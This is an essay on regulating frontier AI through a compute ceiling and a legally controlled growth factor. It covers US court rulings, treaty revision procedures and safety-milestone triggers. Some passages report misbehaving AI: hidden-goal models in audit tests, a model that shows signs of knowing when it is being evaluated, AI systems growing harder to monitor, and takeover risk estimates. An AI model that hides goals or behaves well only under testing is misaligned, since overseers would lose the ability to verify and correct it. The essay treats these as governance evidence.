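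In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress capped "training compute" without defining it, a judge might have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts. Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term, because the Court accepted that a statute may delegate such choices within limits.

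*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most encouraging precedent for delegating g. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough from telephone companies to subsidize services in places such as rural areas, and every quarter the Commission sets the percentage of revenue they must pay. The challengers argued that Congress had to fix a rate or a numerical maximum. The Court disagreed, six to three, finding that the law gave the Commission enough guidance. A company may also advise on the figure, as one does in the FCC's scheme, as long as the Commission decides.

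But Congress probably cannot protect the people who choose g from being dismissed by the president. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress require a good reason for dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treats issuing binding rules for private parties as executive power, and a compute ceiling for developers would surely be such a rule.

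The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* traces the exception to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated independently of the president. The United States therefore probably cannot create a similarly independent body for AI. Giving the Federal Reserve the job of setting the allowance would also be legally doubtful, because the Court was protecting monetary policy.

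Congress could still make it harder for a president to influence a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority, so that the commission could not act without some members of the minority party. It warns, however, that the commission might then act slowly or not at all. The supermajority would also have to be a share of all seats, including empty ones. Otherwise the president could dismiss the members who disagreed and let the rest vote.

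Congress could also create an independent adviser. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. An office like the Congressional Budget Office could publish a recommended g each year without its leaders risking dismissal by the president, but the recommendation would not be binding.

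These rulings strengthen the case for putting more in the statute, at least in the United States. Britain could give a compute committee the kind of independence the Bank of England has, but an American rate-setter would work for a president who might badly want a higher or lower rate. Justice Gorsuch has also suggested that the Court may reconsider broad grants of power to agencies that have lost their independence, which is another reason for Congress to keep the rate-setter's range narrow.

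### Using a limit against one company

A rate-setter who answers to the president might also use the limit to hurt a particular developer. The uniformity of compute limits, which AI Futures Project counts in their favour, matters most as a guard against such abuse. If each company instead had to keep its assessed risk of existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month, a hostile official could pressure the assessors, and the company could not prove that the assessors' estimate was biased.

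This is a strong argument for a single figure, but a body with discretion can choose a single figure too. The argument counts mainly against waivers and exemptions for individual companies, which would bring back the judgement that a uniform rule avoids.

A uniform rule can also affect only some companies. Suppose the baseline is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, g is 1.6, and only one company is preparing a run larger than 6 × 10^26. If the rate-setter cuts g to 1.2, the new ceiling of 6 × 10^26 applies to everyone but stops only that company. A fixed g would prevent this. If the rate-setter has discretion, the best protection is probably to make it publish its evidence and apply the same guide every year, so that a sudden departure from the guide would stand out.

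### A band, a default and a budget

The most promising design puts the outer limits in law and leaves the yearly choice to a body. The law would fix the baseline and a band for g, perhaps 1.0 to 2.0. Each year the body would choose a figure within the band and publish its estimate of a, the figure from its guide, and its reasons for any departure from that figure. If it failed to decide, a default figure would apply.

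The band would not cover every rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, even the lowest permitted figure, 1.0, would let effective compute grow sixfold instead of the planned 4.8-fold. That would be much closer to the plan than the 9.6-fold growth under a fixed 1.6, but shrinking the ceiling, with a figure below 1.0, would require a new law.

A band also becomes very wide over time, since five years at 2.0 would multiply the ceiling by 32 and five years at 1.0 would leave it unchanged. Legislators could therefore add a budget, such as a maximum of tenfold growth over five years (an average g of about 1.585). A rate-setter who allowed g = 2 for two years would have only 2.5-fold growth left for the other three, or about 1.36 a year. Developers asking for a larger run now would also be asking for smaller increases later, which would make the pressure that Kydland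 and Prescott worried about easier to resist. Much of that pressure would presumably move to the legislature when the budget came up for renewal.

Congress should choose the default as carefully as the band. If an American commission needed a supermajority, it might often deadlock, so the default should be one that Congress could live with for years. If unused growth stayed in the budget, I would lean towards a cautious default, such as 1.4, because the rate-setter could make up for a slow year later but could not undo a fast one.

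If estimates of a from several companies stayed close to 3 for some years, legislators could fix g with much less risk. They should also prefer a fixed number if the rate-setter kept raising g whenever a developer had chips waiting. The rate-setter would need more discretion, through a wider band, if other companies' loss records broke as sharply as OpenAI's, or if OpenAI's broke again. Anthropic's curve gives outsiders a second record to compare. If both companies published the compute behind each model, outsiders could better separate improved methods from larger runs.

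Legislators could also check, after five years, whether the rate-setter's choices had kept effective compute closer to the planned path than its guiding formula would have. If they had not, the legislature could replace the committee by writing the formula into law.

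## How the number would be changed, and how quickly

A rate-setter with a legal band for g can change g within that band only as fast as its procedure allows. Several laws and treaties contain numbers that officials are supposed to revise as the evidence changes, and their track records give a fair idea of how long revisions take.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a rate-setter chose g = 4 and then learned that it should have chosen 1.6. Until a change takes legal force, the ceiling keeps climbing at the old rate:

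overshoot = (old g / correct g)^(years of delay)

If the change takes 18 months, the overshoot is (4 / 1.6)^1.5, or about 4. From a baseline of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling would have reached 4 × 10^27 when it should have been 1 × 10^27. (This assumes that the ceiling rises a little every day. If it rises once a year, in January, an 18-month delay lets through either one wrong increase or two, for an overshoot of 2.5 or 6.25.)

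Cutting g to 1.6 at that point would slow the ceiling's growth but not lower it. To return to the original plan, the rate-setter would have to freeze the ceiling for almost three years, and developers would keep any models they had trained in the meantime.

Developers could train several models during an 18-month procedure. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the length of a training run as two to six months. The 13 models in OpenAI's loss record came out about four months apart on average. At that pace, OpenAI would release four or five models in 18 months.

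### Adjustments and amendments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one procedure for changing a number and another for changing what the treaty covers. Governments can deepen the cuts in a chemical already on the list by agreeing on an adjustment. Under Article 2(9), the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. It then binds all parties, including any that voted against it, without needing ratification by their parliaments, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

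Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment, included in UNEP's collection of the treaty texts, replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. A compute treaty could copy either version. Weighting votes by compute would give the United States and China control, while requiring separate majorities of states with and without frontier developers would let either group block a change.

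To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. They used both adjustment and amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustments replaced a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and were in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added further chemicals, needed twenty ratifications and entered into force in August 1992. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 took more than two years to enter into force, and the US Senate did not approve it until 2022.

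The drafters of a compute treaty would have to decide which changes count as adjustments. Changes to the growth factor should, and so should changes to the counting rules. If adding post-training to the count required an amendment, developers could shift their compute growth into post-training for years before it was counted.

The ozone treaty gives some hope that a limit can be revised quickly, but it is weaker evidence that countries would obey a revision they opposed. The parties appear always to have agreed on adjustments by consensus, so no major power has had to accept one it voted against, and a party can leave with a year's notice. Each cut was also easier to accept because chemical companies had found substitutes, whereas frontier developers have no comparable substitute for compute.

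### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in an annex. Member states can make technical or administrative changes to the lists through a simplified procedure. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to decide whether to recommend a proposed change. If it recommends the change and no member state objects within another 90 days, the change passes without a vote. It takes effect 180 days after members are notified, so an unopposed change takes about a year.

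In 2018, attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent missing from the lists. On 16 October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding it, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) by the OPCW, which runs the convention. The Council backed the proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, but in February it declined to recommend Russia's proposal to list other chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*.

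Russia objected to the joint proposal, which sent the matter to the yearly conference of all members. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia changed its position after the others accepted an alternative Russian proposal. The conference approved the Novichok change on 27 November 2019. Members received notice on 10 December, and the change took effect for all of them on 7 June 2020 (OPCW (2020)).

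The process took nearly 20 months, about eight more than an unopposed change would have needed, and Russia got something in return for dropping its objection. If a single government could delay a cut in g, it could bargain in the same way. It could also fairly argue that a growth factor is not a technical matter.

### The EU's compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Officials can revise this threshold, though it is not a cap on compute. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted in a law.

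According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states and then adopts the act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

On paper, this power allows quick changes, but the Commission appears not to have used it by December 2026. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 the Commission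 still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in the law as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

In the meantime the EU amended the AI Act itself in just over eight months. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 as part of a package (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*), and they took force on 27 July 2026. Among other things, they postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). Those obligations would otherwise have applied from 2 August, which gave legislators a deadline. The Commission has no deadline for revising the threshold, and it has left a much simpler procedure unused for longer than the full legislative process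 took.

### Britain's carbon budgets

British law sets a deadline for setting each carbon budget, which limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends a figure, and ministers then propose one, which may differ from the advice if they publish their reasons. Both Houses of Parliament vote to approve or reject the proposed figure but cannot amend it.

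*Thinking through the UK's seventh carbon budget*, a blog post by ekavc, gives the timeline for that budget, which covers 2038 to 2042. The committee recommended 535 million tonnes in February 2025. A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry in September and endorsed the figure the following March. The government laid the draft order at the recommended level on 2 June 2026, and Parliament passed it on 24 June, six days before the legal deadline.

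Parliament therefore needed only 22 days. The inquiry and the government's deliberation took the other fifteen months, which is reasonable for a limit that starts in 2038 but much too slow for g. A law could keep the same three roles and shorten the timetable. If ministers had 30 days to respond to the committee and Parliament took another 22 to vote, a new g could take effect in under two months, and the overshoot in the earlier example would be about 14%.

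### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides, and by what majority | Who may opt out | Time from proposal to legal force | Overshoot if g is 4 and should be 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment (London, 1990) | Any party | All parties, by consensus or, failing that, two-thirds with an extra condition | Nobody | At least 14 months | 2.9 |
| Montreal amendment (London, 1990) | Any party | All parties by two-thirds, then each country by ratifying | Any country that does not ratify | At least 31 months | 11 |
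| Chemical weapons list (Novichok, 2018–20) | Any member | No vote unless a member objects or the Council rejects it; then the conference, by consensus or two-thirds | Nobody | Nearly 20 months | 4.5 |
| EU delegated act (not yet used for the threshold) | Commission | Commission, unless a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects | No member state | Up to 3 or 6 months after adoption, plus drafting | 1.3 to 1.6, plus drafting |
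| UK carbon budget (seventh) | Ministers, on a committee's advice | Both Houses, by simple majority | Nobody | 16 months from the advice | 3.4 |

The Montreal figures include the six months' notice that a proposal needs before the meeting. Amendments aside, none of these procedures lets a government exempt itself by objecting, unlike the Whaling Commission's. Removing the opt-out evidently doesn't have to slow a revision, but requiring ratification or setting no deadline for a decision does.

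### Cutting quickly and raising slowly

A rate-setter for compute should be able to cut g faster than it can raise it, the reverse of the capital buffer's timing, because the effects of setting g too low are easier to undo. If the rate-setter wrongly chooses 1.2 instead of 1.6 for one year, it can put the ceiling back on course by choosing about 2.1 the next. If it wrongly chooses 2, it can correct the ceiling just as easily with 1.28, but developers will already have trained the larger models.

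A treaty could let a simple majority cut g with 30 days' notice, but require a two-thirds majority and six months' notice to raise it. These rules could ratchet g downward because estimates of algorithmic progress are noisy. The body would cut g whenever an estimate jumped, and might struggle to find a two-thirds majority to raise it when the estimate fell back. After a few false alarms, the ceiling would be well below what anyone had intended. Governments that expected this might vote against even a justified cut. To reduce this risk, the treaty could make quick cuts expire unless the body confirms them.

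The body would also need a rule for training runs already under way. Erben and colleagues want developers to notify the regulator when they finalize a run's compute plans, typically three to four weeks before training begins. A cut could exempt any run that a developer had reported to the regulator before the proposal became public. Otherwise, developers would start large runs as soon as they heard that a cut was coming.

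### The figure that applies when nobody agrees

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) shows why the default figure matters even when everyone eventually agrees. If one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, voters compare it with what they will get if they refuse. The worse that outcome is for them, the more the proposer can obtain. In the standard example, rejecting the school board's budget would leave too little money to open the schools, so voters may accept a bigger budget than they want.

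Suppose the member with the deciding vote wants g = 1.6 and judges other figures only by their distance from 1.6.

| Default figure | What the deciding member would accept | Result if the proposer wants 2.4 | Result if the proposer wants 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 only | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The top row shows a risk for anyone who hopes to slow AI development by making a freeze the default. If a government that wants fast growth controls the proposal, it can use the threat of a freeze to get 2.2, more than it would get if the default were 2.0. A default of 1.4 is also cautious but gives that government much less leverage.

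The result depends on the proposer alone choosing the number put to a vote. If members could amend the proposal, the deciding member could propose 1.6 instead. British MPs cannot amend a carbon budget, but an independent committee publishes a figure before ministers propose theirs, so ministers who proposed something very different would have to explain why. A compute law could go further and make the committee's recommendation the default.

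Treaties have used defaults of this kind. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the 50% cut would apply from 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, so a minority could keep the cut in place. The EU's threshold also has a default, though nobody seems to have thought of it that way. If the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^25 and the rules cover more models every year.

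### Emergency cuts that expire

Even a two-month procedure may be too slow after a serious accident, so the MIRI draft allows emergency changes that lapse after 30 days unless confirmed. American drug law already has a similar procedure with longer periods. The Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new drug with 30 days' notice if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban ends after two years, or three with an extension.

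The agency used this power in February 2018 to ban a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl. The ban's expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but Congress extended the ban several times before making it permanent in July 2025. Developers would have some grounds to fear that a temporary freeze on compute would last just as long.

A short freeze would do them little harm, though. If g is 1.6, the ceiling would miss about 12% growth during a 90-day freeze, and the rate-setter could restore this later. The law could bar an official from renewing a freeze on the same evidence, so a second freeze would require new facts or a vote.

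This power should cover only cuts and freezes. An emergency increase cannot be fully undone when it expires, because a developer could start a larger training run under it and keep the resulting model. If a national rate-setter needs to raise the allowance in response to a surge in Chinese training, a fast version of the ordinary procedure would be safer.

### The case against frequent revision

Developers order chips and arrange electricity years before they train anything in a new data centre. If g could be anywhere between 1.2 and 2.0 each year, the ceiling three years from now could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8 times today's. Companies that cannot predict the ceiling will either build too much, and then press for permission to use it, or build too little.

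Britain sets each carbon budget about twelve years ahead partly for this reason, and the law lets ministers change one only if circumstances have changed significantly. When Parliament passed the seventh budget, Nigel Topping, chair of the Climate Change Committee, welcomed the "long-term certainty" it gave businesses and investors (*Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*).

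Reviews also attract lobbying. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold tenfold to 10^26 quickly, ideally before the rules began to apply in August 2025. The request may have been sensible, since Erben and colleagues recommended the same figure so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. But the EU threshold only determines which developers have extra duties. Under a growth allowance with g = 1.6, a tenfold increase would equal almost five years of permitted growth, so developers would spend more on lobbying for it.

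Erben and colleagues also point out that developers could time their projects around known review dates, or disclose information selectively to influence the result. They still favour continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with reviews twice a year. Regulators could publish non-binding projections to help developers plan, allow emergency changes, and set a minimum gap between ordinary ones.

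The objection seems stronger against large changes than against frequent ones. Companies can plan for small yearly changes within a published range, much as they can forecast the EU's emissions reserve from its formula. One ordinary decision a year, with a limit on each increase in g, would probably give developers enough certainty if the rate-setter could also impose a short freeze.

A fast procedure helps little, however, if the evidence arrives late. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but the company did not publish the record until November. If g had been 4 when it should have been 1.6, the ceiling would have reached twice its proper level in those nine months, before anyone outside the company had seen a reason to propose a change.

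## Tying permitted growth to safety research milestones

If evidence tends to reach the rate-setter late, legislators could require developers to produce it before they may increase their compute faster. The law would set a low default growth factor, g, and raise it only when a developer achieved one of the safety results listed in the law. Each result would be a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that changes g when met. People would then argue mostly about whether a result was real, and less about whether g should be 1.4 or 1.6.

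Triggers are attractive mainly because they reward safety work. A developer that solves a safety problem is allowed a larger training run, while under an ordinary allowance it gets the same ceiling as a developer that ignores the problem. Governments also have less to bargain over each year, because the law already sets the consequences of a pass. The developer has to show that growth is safe, whereas a regulator cutting an ordinary allowance has to show that growth is dangerous.

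One objection is that developers may meet the milestones without solving the underlying safety problems, for example with a monitor that catches every kind of misbehaviour in the test and little else. Another is that developers may never meet the milestones, because nobody knows whether some safety problems have solutions. Growth would then stay at the default for years, and developers would press certifiers to pass them anyway.

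Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls rules of this type conditional pacing and raises a different worry. If a rule delays training runs while researchers keep finding better methods, unused methods pile up, and progress may come in a burst once the runs go ahead. This should be less of a problem under a growth allowance than under a ban, since developers keep training models in the meantime and a pass raises only the growth factor. Even with triggers, inspectors still have to check that a developer without a pass isn't doing a larger run in an undeclared data centre.

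### Company scaling policies

AI companies have had their own triggers since 2023. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Christopher Painter, policy director at METR, describes their frontier safety policies as conditional red lines, which specify what capabilities call for more security or safety measures. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies.

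The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came fairly close to regulating growth. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. This is a good example of a trigger working under uncertainty, though the protections were much less of a burden on Anthropic than a pause would have been.

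In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors continued. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 policy has two main thresholds. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still uses both labels and covers tests for High and Critical capabilities in biology, Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, and High capabilities in AI self-improvement.

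Unlike a milestone schedule, these policies let a company keep growing until a dangerous capability appears, at which point it must add safeguards. If its tests miss the capability, nothing slows it down, whereas a milestone schedule keeps a developer without a convincing test at the low default. None of the policies sets a yearly growth factor. A company can also rewrite the trigger it has to obey, which a law would prevent.

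### A monthly limit on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would eventually like to see a more ambitious condition, a limit on risk. Several outside assessors embedded in each company would estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight at every company, and require the average to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

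The 1% comes from an illustration with three frontier companies. In it, AI developed at full speed would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and calculates that each company could then run an average risk of about 1% a month.

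The combined risk depends heavily on how long the period lasts. Three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk for 18 months produce a combined risk of about 42%, which roughly fits a total of 40%. But the rule is supposed to slow development. If it stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would permit a combined risk of about 60%, and holding the total to 40% would require a monthly limit nearer 0.6%. A legislature that used this method should therefore cap the total risk as well as the monthly risk.

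The group admits that 1% is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

A limit on risk would reward some precautions that a limit on compute would not. A company could earn room to grow by choosing a safer design that needed ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. A risk limit would also slow companies most when their models were most dangerous, unlike a constant cap on research compute.

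The same post lists several weaknesses. Companies would pressure the assessors, few people are competent to make such estimates, and a monthly figure gives companies little reason to do research that takes years to produce results. METR already publishes risk reports based on inside access, but the one that AI Futures Project cites gives no numerical estimate of risk. A trigger that depends on distinguishing a 0.9% risk from a 1.1% risk therefore requires far more precision than assessors have so far shown.

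### A quarter of compute for safety

A simpler condition is to require companies to devote a set share of their compute to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes 25% by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, described in the post as arguably the worst AI attack so far. By the post's estimates, Chernobyl did $700 billion in damage and the hack did $3 billion to $6 billion. Chernobyl was therefore roughly 120 to 230 times as damaging, which is seven or eight doublings. On the post's assumption that danger doubles with every five points on the index, an AI disaster the size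 of Chernobyl would become possible at a score of about 203 to 208.

The post calls this assumption heavily simplified, and it is hard to defend. The index measures performance on tests, and one hack is a poor basis for estimating the damage a given score makes possible. The threshold may also come too late, because in AI Futures Project's model, AI that dominates top experts comes at about 210, only one doubling later. The post says 25% is obviously not enough, but defends the proposal as something companies might accept and governments could build on.

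Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety work would be an even smaller share of the company's total compute.

The definition of safety compute would matter as much as the percentage. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring counted as safety compute, a company might get most of the way to 25% without doing any new research. Westover and Sheffield (2026, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*) would classify doubtful work as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing a harmful one. Larsen and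 Dean think extra auditing measures could hold the error in companies' compute reports to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat.

An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers some theoretical support for requiring companies to devote compute to safety research. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan also finds that committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities. These results assume that safety compute produces safety knowledge. Because a company could devote the full 25% share to safety research and learn nothing, there is reason to reward results instead.

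### A schedule with three milestones

Suppose a law sets g at 1.3 for a developer that has passed no milestones, 1.5 after one, 1.75 after two and 2.0 after all three. These numbers and the tests below are illustrative.

| Milestone | Test | Certifier | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Testers instruct the developer's best model to attempt forbidden actions during ordinary work, and its monitors catch at least 95% | A government AI institute | A catch rate below 90% in a quarterly retest, or a serious incident that the monitors missed |
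| Hidden goals | Outsiders train 30 models, half of them with a secret goal, and the developer's auditors identify at least 90% of the secret goals with few false alarms | A panel of independent researchers, who keep the goals secret | A failed yearly repeat, or proof that the auditors cleared a released model with a hidden goal |
| Carry-over | A published method for reducing deception works, unchanged, on a model at least five times as large as the one its inventors used | Two outside laboratories that test it separately | The method fails on the developer's next frontier model |

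A reversal would lower g by one step immediately. Who pays the certifiers also matters, since they will face a good deal of pressure.

From a baseline of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling for a developer that passed no milestones would reach 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP after four years. If the developer passed one milestone at the end of each of the first three years, its ceiling would reach 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about the same as with a constant g of 1.6. Even at the default rate, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year if algorithms improved threefold a year.

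Each developer would have to pass the safety tests with its own systems. If one company's pass raised the limit for all, its rivals could grow faster without doing any of the safety work. Separate limits would lose the protection that a uniform limit gives against a hostile government, though giving every developer the same tests and publishing the scores would help.

Certifiers will make mistakes. Suppose a developer has not really achieved any of the three results, and each certifier wrongly passes it one time in ten, independently of the others:

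chance of at least one false pass = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1 − 0.729 = 0.271

There is a 27% chance that g rises when it should not, but only a 0.1% chance that all three certifiers are wrong and g goes to 2.0.

The errors may not be independent, though. A model that can tell when people are testing it might behave well in all three tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated. If the certifiers were always wrong together, the chance of at least one false pass would fall to 10%, but the chance of three false passes would rise from 0.1% to 10%. After a year at 2.0 instead of 1.3, the ceiling would be 54% too high, and the rate-setter would have to freeze it for about twenty months to return to the default path.

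Retakes would make false passes more likely too. A developer that could take one of these tests five times would have a 41% chance of a false pass, if each attempt were independent. The law should limit attempts and make certifiers count failed attempts.

### Whether anyone can judge safety research

Some safety results are easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it on a small model in runs of about half an hour. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations,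 and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

This is encouraging for the carry-over milestone, which requires slightly more than the agents achieved. But if an AI agent can improve a public benchmark score this easily, a developer could meet a milestone defined by that score in a few weeks, and the milestone would do little to limit growth. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could use an objective score to tell whether a fix worked. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

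frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws a similar line between tasks with an easily verified score and questions such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A growth allowance exists to control the arrival of larger, smarter models, so that question is the one its milestones most need to answer.

Where no score exists, certifiers have to rely on judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs, counting only judgements they were strongly confident in. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and even on those the estimated agreement is 77%.

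The best AI model matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two of them scored near chance and one below it. These results suggest that general improvements in AI have not yet produced a reliable automatic certifier. They don't show that models are getting worse, because the margin of error for each model in the original test was about ten percentage points.

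*TASTE* may understate how well careful judges could assess research. A comment on the LessWrong version estimates that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal; a certifier could spend months. Certifiers would also judge finished results, which are easier to assess than plans. But legislators would need the same kind of judgement as *TASTE*'s researchers to choose which results should count as milestones.

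A result that met a safety milestone can also stop being true. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, has tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) adds that recent incidents, including one in the institute's own tests, show that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend. Many monitoring methods are new, and researchers understand their limits poorly (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

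A developer could therefore pass the monitoring milestone honestly in 2027 and fail it in 2028 without changing its monitors, so the schedule needs quarterly retests. This possibility also strengthens the objection that milestones may never be met, because they may be getting harder to meet.

Tests also become outdated. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything new about what AI can do, although some difficult ones still distinguish between models. A law that named a particular test would need a way to replace it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, argued in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them.

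### Catch limits set by formula

Fishery managers have used conditional limits for decades. A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that changes the permitted catch when the estimated stock changes. For many fish on the American Pacific coast, managers start cutting the catch below its usual share of the stock when the stock falls below 40% of its unfished size, and the permitted catch reaches zero at 10%. Like the bank capital buffer's formula, the rule changes the limit gradually between two thresholds.

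Southern bluefin tuna is one of the best cases for such rules. By 2011 the stock had fallen to roughly 5% of its unfished size. That year the governments that fish for it, including Japan and Australia, adopted a formula that resets the catch limit every three years using catch rates and a survey of young fish. They hoped the stock would reach 20% by 2035, and a 2020 assessment found that it already had. The catch limit had nearly doubled in the meantime. The formula doesn't explain the whole recovery, since the governments had already cut quotas, Japan's especially, after a review found evidence of large unreported catches.

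Canada's northern cod fishery shows how a rule fails when the estimates are wrong. In the 1980s Canada aimed to catch about a fifth of the stock each year. Scientists relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high because the remaining fish gathered where trawlers could find them. The stock was much smaller than they thought, so the fleet was taking far more than a fifth of it. When scientists revised their estimates and recommended a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, the government chose 235,000. It closed the fishery in 1992.

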